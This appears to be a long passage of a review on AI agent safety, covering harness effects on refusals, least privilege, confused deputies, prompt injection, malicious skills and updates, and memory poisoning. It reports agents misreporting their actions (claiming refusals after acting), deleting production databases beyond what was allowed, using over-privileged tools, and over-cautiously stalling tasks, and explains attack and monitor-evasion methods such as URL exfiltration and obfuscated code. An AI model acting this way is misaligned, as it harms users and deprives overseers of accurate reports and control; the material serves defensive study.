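Plain text did not raise refusals for every model. GPT-5.4-mini refused 57.4% of harmful tasks with SafeKeep and 66.4% with the version that kept the schemas. But the schema version handled only about 57% of harmless tasks correctly, compared with 87% for SafeKeep, so the plain format mainly prevented unnecessary refusals for this model.

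### Retrieved web pages

Retrieval gives a model a tool and also adds outside text to its context. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion weights and GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. On one test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini refused 96%, 85% and 89%, respectively. Both kinds of retrieval lowered refusals for both models, but the wider access of web search didn't always lower them further than Wikipedia did.

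Yu and colleagues also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, from which other developers had removed the internal directions linked to refusal. On the bias tests, some ordinary models with retrieval refused less often than their uncensored versions without it. But on both tests of harmful requests, the uncensored versions refused least.

The paper's results for safety prompts are mixed once outside text enters the context, although it concludes that the prompts fail. With Wikipedia, a prompt telling the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns raised Llama 3.2-3B's refusal rate from 86% to 97%, almost the original 98%. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 85% to 76%.

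Better search results did not make the agents much safer or less safe, so Yu and colleagues blame the mere presence of retrieved text. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, disagree, and their experiment controls the pages more closely. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page on its relevance to the request and on whether it discouraged or enabled the harmful act. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages for eight open models with 3 to 32 billion weights:

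| Condition | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |
| Relevant page fetched as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |
| As above, but only pages that oppose the harmful act | 2.25 |
| As above, but with an off-topic page | 1.72 |

Off-topic pages left the score close to the baseline, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the increase. Relevant pages raised the score even when they warned against the act. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page but wrote one when given a page about evacuating a building. The pages often lacked the harmful details, so Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates related knowledge in the model's weights. Masking the topic's keywords restored refusals, which supports this explanation. But an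 off-topic page also makes it easy for the model to give the harmless answer that the page doesn't contain what the user wants, which could explain some of the difference between off-topic and relevant pages.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A search engine normally returns pages about the user's request, so most of the text that Yu and colleagues' agents retrieved was probably relevant.

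Timing had a smaller effect than relevance. Fetching the page in an earlier turn lowered the average by 0.22 points compared with fetching it as part of the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues interpret this as a commitment effect, in which a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it.

### A large study with small average effects

Changing the harness around a model can have much less effect than adding tools or web pages. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered predictions in advance and collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models. Each model answered the same questions directly and in three harnesses:

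- ReAct, the loop of reasoning and acting, with a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- A multi-agent harness, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer before the first copy revises it.
- Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them, and combines the results.

The four tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether the model refuses the right requests. The pooled safety rate was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as practically equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

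| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The differences were larger on individual tests. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4, while the average across models rose by only 0.4.

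These results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' because the experiments measured different things. None of Gringras's three tools could cause harm, and models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were unsafe requests that a model should refuse. The study is strong evidence that extra reasoning steps or a critic have little effect on average scores on ordinary safety questions, but it provides little evidence about whether a model with a payment tool or a patient database would refuse to misuse it.

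### When the harness changes the test

Much of the map-reduce effect came from how the harness handled multiple-choice questions. The model calls that answered the separate parts usually received only a sub-question, without the answer options. In a traced sample of 150 questions, 75 had options when they entered the harness. The options never reached the first sub-question call, and they reached the second for three questions and the third for five. Only the final call received the full question again, along with several answers written without the options.

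Gringras then reran 200 questions on bias and misconceptions with five models, this time including the options in every call. The models had lost 173 safe answers in total under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. The recovery was 91% for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

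The lost options would matter in a real product. If map-reduce dropped "refundable fares only" from a traveller's request, the traveller could end up with the wrong ticket. That error would come from missing information, so it wouldn't show that the model had become less careful.

The answer format affects scores even without a harness such as map-reduce. When Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options, the open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on social bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

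Gringras's own results show how easily such figures can change. An earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the gap on the bias test as 16.2 points, more than three times the revised figure. It also attributed the effect of map-reduce to format. The revised paper is more cautious on this point because the format experiment gave every model call the full question, and so did not test the harness that had caused the drop. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

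Too much caution can also lower a safety score. On the bias test, the multi-agent harness cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that state the answer, while accuracy rose slightly on passages that leave it open. A follow-up experiment kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the wording of the review. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. It also made them answer "unknown" more often when the passage contained the answer.

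### Following a bank's rules

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents in a simulated bank where their actions had consequences. Four mid-sized open models handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, under rules based on European financial law. A program checked the actions each agent carried out, which avoids the problems of scoring text.

The average share of correct cases again varied little, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 82.1% correctly when it had to search for the bank's policy, the lowest of the four models, and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, the highest. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash varied by only 1.9 points across all five harnesses. The test for whether harness effects differed between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive.

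Many of the violations were failures of capability. Customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the agents often miscounted the days. Accuracy on these cases stayed between 67% and 71% in every harness, and the reviewer didn't help, probably because it made the same mistake. An agent that breaks a rule because it can't count days needs a date calculator rather than more refusal training.

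In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Typically it processed a late withdrawal, then replied that the deadline had passed. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The design of the test may explain part of this, because the customer's second message was scripted and often assumed that the agent had refused. The rate was also highest (41%) in a harness that made the model list its actions before writing its message, and the model sometimes corrected its date calculation in between.

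### The same models in three agent products

Large harness effects appear when the tasks themselves are attacks. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 tasks that lead to harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable, such as completing a configuration file that opens a back door. They ran them in Claude Code, in the open-source agent OpenClaw and in IFlow, a harness for multi-step workflows. The six models that they tested in all three had these attack success rates:

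| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Three of the six models had higher attack rates in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, although the paper describes Claude Code as consistently safer. The averages are close, at 55% for Claude Code and 57% for OpenClaw. IFlow was worse for every model and averaged 83%.

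These rates depend on both propensity and capability. Kimi K2 may have refused more often in Claude Code, or it may have worked badly there and failed to finish the attacks. Running harmless tasks of similar difficulty in each harness would distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence from frontier models

The largest falls in refusals, including Llama 3.1-8B's drop from 58% to 3%, occur in small open models, but leading proprietary models also show smaller falls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. The average failure rate rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open models, a relative increase of a little under a fifth in both groups.

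Frontier models can also refuse a request in words but still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 17,420 simulated tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Every model sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. In most of the fields, any call to a tool holding sensitive data counted as forbidden, so some of these models read private records but did not reveal them, which is still a breach but a less serious one than disclosure.

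The retrieval effect is much weaker in most proprietary models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised Nawal and colleagues' score by an average of 0.45 points in open models, but by 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The increases in two Gemini models, 0.39 and 0.61, were closer to the open-model average. Fetching the page in an earlier turn helped in five of six models outside the main group but had the opposite effect in DeepSeek-V3.

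The schema-format explanation is least certain for frontier models, because researchers can't examine a model's internal activity without its weights. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash refused only about 40% of harmful agent tasks, but they published no chat results for the same tasks, so the size of any drop in refusal rates from chat to agent tasks is unknown. The gains from SafeKeep suggest that format matters for these models too. A direct test would give a frontier agent the same tools in both formats, with no extra safety check, and count the harmful calls in each.

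Differences between models in the same harness are better established. Opus 4.6 had the second-highest direct safety score in Gringras's study but the largest loss under map-reduce, so a good result in a chat did not predict a small loss. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models may lose less or more. To measure the loss for any model, an operator would have to run the harmful requests through the finished system, with its tools and harness, and check the log of actions as well as the replies.

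## Permissions and the size of possible harm

When an agent attempts something harmful, the damage depends largely on its authority, meaning what its credentials and permissions allow. Most current models can write a command that deletes a database, but the command has no effect unless the harness runs it with a credential that the database accepts.

Authority to do something is also different from approval to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid credential for an action that its user never delegated. For example, an assistant with the company's payment card can buy a first-class ticket even if the traveller asked for economy.

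### Least privilege

The main rule for limiting authority appeared in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which proposed that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

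In one example, an airline reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list. A police request for the list therefore has to go to the right level of management.

A user may be able to do more than a list of their permissions shows. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could open a file, Saltzer and Schroeder would also check whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara could change who may change them, and so on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly might still get it deleted by editing the access policy, retrieving an administrator's stored token or asking another service to delete it.

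### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply to a program that works for several people. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. When a customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

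The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy notes that the code was correct until the engineers added the new permission.

Hardy's solution replaced file names with references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Customers could then pass on only the rights they already had. Security engineers call such a reference a "capability", a sense of the word unrelated to how well a system performs a task.

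An AI agent can become a confused deputy when it uses its own credentials on behalf of its users. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that can read every code repository. An employee without access to one of them can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Goel suggests giving the agent a token limited to the requesting user's permissions, although such tokens take work to manage and can interrupt tasks. An outsider may also instruct the agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads.

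### What a larger credential does to expected loss

A simple calculation shows why authority matters so much. Let p be the probability that a task includes a harmful action, and V the value that the action destroys. The expected loss per task is then

L = p × V.

With invented figures, this gives:

| Configuration | p | V | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 |
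| Half the error rate | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 |
| Original error rate, larger credential | 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |

Halving the error rate saves $1 per task, while the larger credential adds $1,998. The error rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to two in a million, to offset the larger credential. That would be very hard to verify. If an evaluator sees no harmful actions in n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 tasks without a harmful action, compared with 1.5 million for two in a million.

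With the larger credential, an average of two tasks in 1,000 lose $1 million each and the rest lose nothing, which gives the average loss of $2,000 per task. The probability of at least one loss in n tasks is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 18% for 100 tasks and 86% for 1,000. A company that tried the credential on 100 tasks would therefore probably see no loss and might conclude that it was safe. If the company had only $200,000, the first loss would bankrupt it, and its customers or creditors would bear much of the rest.

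The example assumes that every harmful action destroys everything the credential gives access to. Most real mistakes would destroy less, so $2,000 is an upper limit for that error rate.

### The argument that permissions matter more than ability

The calculation suggests a more general argument:

1. Every agent sometimes takes a harmful action, either by mistake or because someone manipulates it.
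2. The action can directly damage only what the agent's credentials reach.
3. Written instructions do not reduce that reach.
4. One new credential can multiply the reach by a thousand or more, while replacing one capable model with another usually changes the rate of harmful actions by much less.
5. A change of permissions can therefore alter risk more than a change in the model's ability.

There is good evidence that agents take harmful actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study in which Zhou and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and harness, and 68% of 6,560 runs triggered a warning sign for unsafe behaviour. The researchers had built hazards into the tasks, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

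An accident in July 2025 shows how instructions can fail to prevent harm. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had access to the database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it.

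Replit responded by changing what the agent was permitted to do as well as how it behaved. In a post reproduced by SFist (2025), its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on the development copy then cannot delete live data by mistake, whichever model it uses. Replit also developed a planning-only mode. SaaStr had complained that the lack of one meant users could not discuss ideas without risking changes to live code.

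The comparison of sizes is less certain because it depends on which changes an operator is considering. In Feng and colleagues' attack tests, success rates ranged from 20.4% to 90.0% across models and harnesses, a factor of about four. That is much less than a factor of a thousand, but more than the factor of 1.5 from a credential that raises the reach from $1,000 to $1,500. Authority also adds no direct risk if the model cannot use it. The argument is therefore strongest for capable models and large increases in access.

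### Dangerous text and unintended access

Restricting a model's permissions does not limit the harm when the harmful output is text. If a model explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the reader could cause the harm, so removing the model's credentials would not prevent it. The risk depends on what the model knows and whether it refuses to answer. A read-only credential prevents an agent from changing customer records, but the agent can still reveal them in its output.

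A capable model may also find access that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for managing car-rental reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deleting stored data. One request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

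A defender of the argument could count every credential an agent can find as part of its authority. The accident then supports the argument, because a token limited to web domains could not have deleted the database. But a less capable agent might never have found or used the token. The reach V therefore depends partly on the agent's ability, and an operator cannot estimate it from the intended permissions alone.

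The possibility of recovery also affects the size of possible harm. V. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that deletions made through its dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, so people had time to undo them. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended the delay to more kinds of deletion. A delay lowers the likely loss without taking away any permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* goes further and recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete or alter its backups.

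### Permissions that are too narrow

Reducing access can also make mistakes more likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's self-reported account of a year with internal agents. Agents with narrow permissions had to make decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. This is only one account, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a travel assistant that cannot read the traveller's calendar will book more flights that clash with meetings.

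Removing a permission lowers V in the formula but may raise p. If V falls tenfold and p doubles, the expected loss falls by 80%. The expected loss rises only if p increases by a larger factor than V falls. This is most likely when an operator removes access to information that the agent needs but could do little harm with.

Operators can often avoid this problem by setting read and write access separately. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and settings without being able to change them. If it proposed returning to an earlier version, the operator could issue a credential that allows only that change and expires afterwards. Broader read access would still give the agent more information that it could leak.

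### Whether agents choose more power than they need

An agent may hold several permissions and still use only the weakest one that does the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the employee database. The limited tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test whether the agent would try again or switch to a more powerful tool.

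With six of the 11 models, the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model can greatly affect this rate. Errors also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

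Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of unnecessarily powerful tools. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's use of such tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically on tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's use of them from 64.9% to 27.0%.

A cheaper approach is to label each tool's power. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios with a note in each tool specification, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to use the minimum permissions and retry at the same level first. In their version, each limited tool failed once and then worked, so the agent never needed a powerful one. The table shows how often each model used one at any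 point:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

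An eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, often called tools that did not exist, which makes its results hard to compare.

Labels alone often only delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it switched after one error. With labels, it tried each of the three limited tools once, then switched. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully. The labelled run would count as a success under Yang and colleagues' measure, because the agent tried every limited tool before switching. For Kimi K2.5, the rate without help is 18.0% by that measure, compared with 87.3% in the table.

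The content of the labels mattered. Notes about response time, in the same format, did not significantly reduce early switching for any model and increased it by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-v3.2. Even with labels and the instruction, four of the seven models in the table used a powerful tool in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate, but it often tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help.

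These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because every limited tool failed at first. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. Goel found that GPT-5.1, even without planned failures, used a command line in four of ten runs when simpler file tools would have sufficed. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

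An operator can remove powerful tools instead of relying on the agent not to use them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised its use. An assistant summarising an email, for example, would have no tool for sending or deleting mail. In the paper's tests, this prevented attackers from triggering the hidden tools. The protection failed when attackers could forge the authorisation, and it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after a legitimate approval. The method also rates the risk of each tool separately, so it misses tools that are dangerous only in combination.

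### Permissions that combine across agents

Two agents that share data may be able to disclose information that neither could disclose alone, even if each has only the permissions its job requires. Suppose one company agent can read all internal mail but cannot send messages outside the company, and a second agent, which books travel, can message airlines but cannot read the mail. If both use the same notes file, the mail agent could copy a confidential merger date into it, and the booking agent could send that date to an airline.

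The combination of agents' permissions can also undermine an approval. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes one agent that requests access to a restricted item and another that decides whether to release it. The requesting agent also writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence a decision about its own access. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this.

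Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations. It starts by placing a company's resources in a tree of departments and measuring the distance between two of them as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F, from 1 to 2, reflects their sensitivity. If the only such unit is the whole company, D is 0. The method then looks for pairs of agents that can communicate, either directly or because one can write to something the other reads. If the permissions that connect them span a large enough distance, it records a link. An agent's effective authority includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach through these links.

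In the approval example, the requesting agent can write a finance report and the deciding agent can read an engineering policy. Finance and engineering share a division one level below the top, so D is 1. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which just meets Parisel's chosen threshold.

This measure's main weakness is that organisational distance is a poor guide to harm. Two agents in the same finance team could request and approve a fraudulent payment, but their permissions might score only 0.014, well below the threshold. Parisel acknowledges that the distance does not measure the severity of an action. The method has also been tried only on an invented company with ten agents, so there is no evidence of how many real problems it would find or false alarms it would raise.

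Permissions can also combine through ordinary software. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start the company's automated release process. That process has credentials for the live system, so the agent can change that system by editing a script and starting a release. In Goel's small experiment, scripts run this way leaked secrets in all ten runs that had no safeguards.

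Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified two main unsolved problems: enforcing permissions at each tool call and limiting the permissions that agents hold in combination. Even a small company would have many combinations to check, since ten agents form 90 ordered pairs in which one might influence another. Giving one agent a new permission can therefore change the effective authority of other agents, even if their own settings stay the same.

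## Untrusted content and third-party components

An outsider without any of an agent's credentials can still misuse its authority by getting text or code into the system. The risk depends partly on how exposed the system is to untrusted sources, meaning sources that someone other than the user or operator can write to, such as most web pages, incoming email and third-party plug-ins. A plug-in's code can also do harm without reaching the model, because the harness runs it directly.

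The number of untrusted sources is a poor measure of exposure, because models rely on some sources more than others. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the agent. Misleading text in places such as product descriptions worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16% of the in-store tasks. When the researchers altered tool results or the agent's standing instructions, four of the models failed more than 80% of the time in some tests. An outsider would need more access to make these changes, but a plug-in's supplier already controls the results it returns.

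### Why text can act as an instruction

The model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to treat an email only as information rather than as instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that following instructions in text is also what makes these models useful.

Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model's context has no equally firm boundary between commands and data.

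An attacker can reach the model more directly through a tool specification than through an email, because the specification enters the context before the model makes any tool call. The specification can therefore influence tasks that don't need the tool.

Agents are most likely to follow hidden instructions that seem to be part of the task. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini in four harnesses and hid instructions in a report it had to summarise. Crude commands and false claims of authority failed in all four. When the hidden text described opening a protected file as part of writing a complete summary, the agent opened the file in three of the four harnesses, but it never revealed the contents in its answer.

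### The dangerous combination

Willison argues that a system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker uses the untrusted content to reach the system and the outgoing channel to extract the private data, so removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

Suppose the travel assistant can search an employee's mailbox, including mail from strangers, but needs approval to send a message or make a payment. It can access private data and untrusted content, but cannot send anything out unsupervised. The operator then adds a plug-in that shows hotel photos. The plug-in has no credentials and cannot read mail, but it loads a picture from any web address the model gives it, and a web address can contain text. A stranger's email could now lead the model to put private information into an address on the stranger's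 server. The plug-in would then send that information to the stranger by requesting the picture, without anyone's approval.

Someone who reviewed only the plug-in would probably find nothing wrong. The operator could keep it and avoid the unsafe combination by allowing pictures only from addresses supplied by a trusted booking service. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly recommends that a travel assistant not visit addresses it has constructed itself.

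Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. An agent can also switch between permitted pairs. For example, it could research hotels on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening an employee's files.

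### Cases the rule misses

Willison's original rule covers only data theft, so it misses attacks that don't need to get data out, such as making the assistant cancel a booking. Meta's version covers these attacks by counting changes of state. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), from Willison's newsletter, describes this as an improvement.

Willison later objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change state can be harmful even without private data. For instance, an agent that reads web pages and edits a public wiki could fill the wiki with falsehoods. Untrusted text alone can also do harm, such as by leading an assistant to recommend an overpriced hotel. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in answers and that it supplements least privilege. The rule is best read as a minimum requirement for preventing the worst outcomes.

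The rule treats each new session as a fresh start, which leaves a more serious gap when memory persists between sessions. On Monday, the travel assistant could read a stranger's email with sending disabled and save a note from it. On Tuesday, the harness could load that note with strangers' mail blocked and sending enabled. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, yet an instruction in Monday's email can make the assistant send out data it can access on Tuesday. An operator could close this gap by counting a write to memory as a change of state, but Monday's session would then need supervision.

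Several agents can similarly divide the properties among themselves. Lazer and colleagues gave one component no tools but automatically passed the text it decoded to another component that could create files. The second component fully carried out the hidden instruction in three of the four harnesses.

### Adding a third-party skill

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user's request is harmless but a skill, or the files around it, contains an attack. It includes 155 attacks on 47 ordinary tasks. After each run, a program checks the files and logs for evidence of the specific harm, so an agent that only discusses the attack doesn't count as a failure.

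Across nine combinations of model and harness, the attacks' success rate ranged from 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. Misleading examples and reference material worked 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for tampering with the programs that the agent ran, so the agents seem to have been warier of suspicious software.

A completed task is weak evidence that a skill is safe. On a sample of 60 cases, GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one, and some attacks succeeded in runs that also completed the user's task. Researchers designed the harmful skills, so these rates don't show how often a user would encounter one in a public registry.

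### Updating an approved tool

An update can make a safe tool harmful after the operator has approved it. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with simple tools, such as one that tidies text, then updated them without changing their names, descriptions or inputs. The new code still did the job, but also leaked a dummy credential, placed an unauthorised order or altered a file. The main experiment covered seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, all with the same model.

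The hidden action succeeded in 100.0% of tasks, and the user received the correct result in 99.6%. The success rate is unsurprising, because the researchers wrote the code and the tool already had the permissions it needed. The more useful finding is that the seven harnesses let the new code run under the old approval. Some asked the user to approve individual calls, but those approvals didn't involve checking the code.

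This attack works without prompt injection. The model makes an ordinary call and receives an ordinary result, so even a model that resisted every malicious instruction would be no safer. Limiting what the tool's own process can read and contact would still help.

In a comparison test, updates that changed the tool's description to request an extra call succeeded only 20.2% of the time on average, because the model had to make that call for them to work.

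Reviewing the code again after each update helps, but it has costs. Kan and colleagues tested three kinds of check:

- **File comparison.** A threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones.
- **Code review by a language model.** This rejected 98.3% of malicious updates in readable code. After the researchers disguised the code with a commercial protection tool, it rejected only 6.7%, and the attack succeeded 85.0% of the time.
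- **A trial run in isolation.** This caught all 30 malicious updates in the main test and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless versions. It missed a version designed to stay inactive during the trial.

Trial runs on long documents took 113 seconds on average, compared with 18 for a code review. Model fees were under one cent in both cases, so the delay may matter more than the price. Kan and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact code examined, so that any change cancels the approval. A digital signature alone wouldn't be enough, because a trusted supplier can sign a harmful update. They cite XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door.

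### Adding lasting memory

Memory can turn one exposure into a lasting change in behaviour. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to a particular address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the statement as a preference could leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

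Text can enter an agent's memory without a direct order to save it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe three indirect routes in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The agent may follow standing instructions to save useful facts, summarise a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill. Across two agents, their attacks succeeded about half the time.

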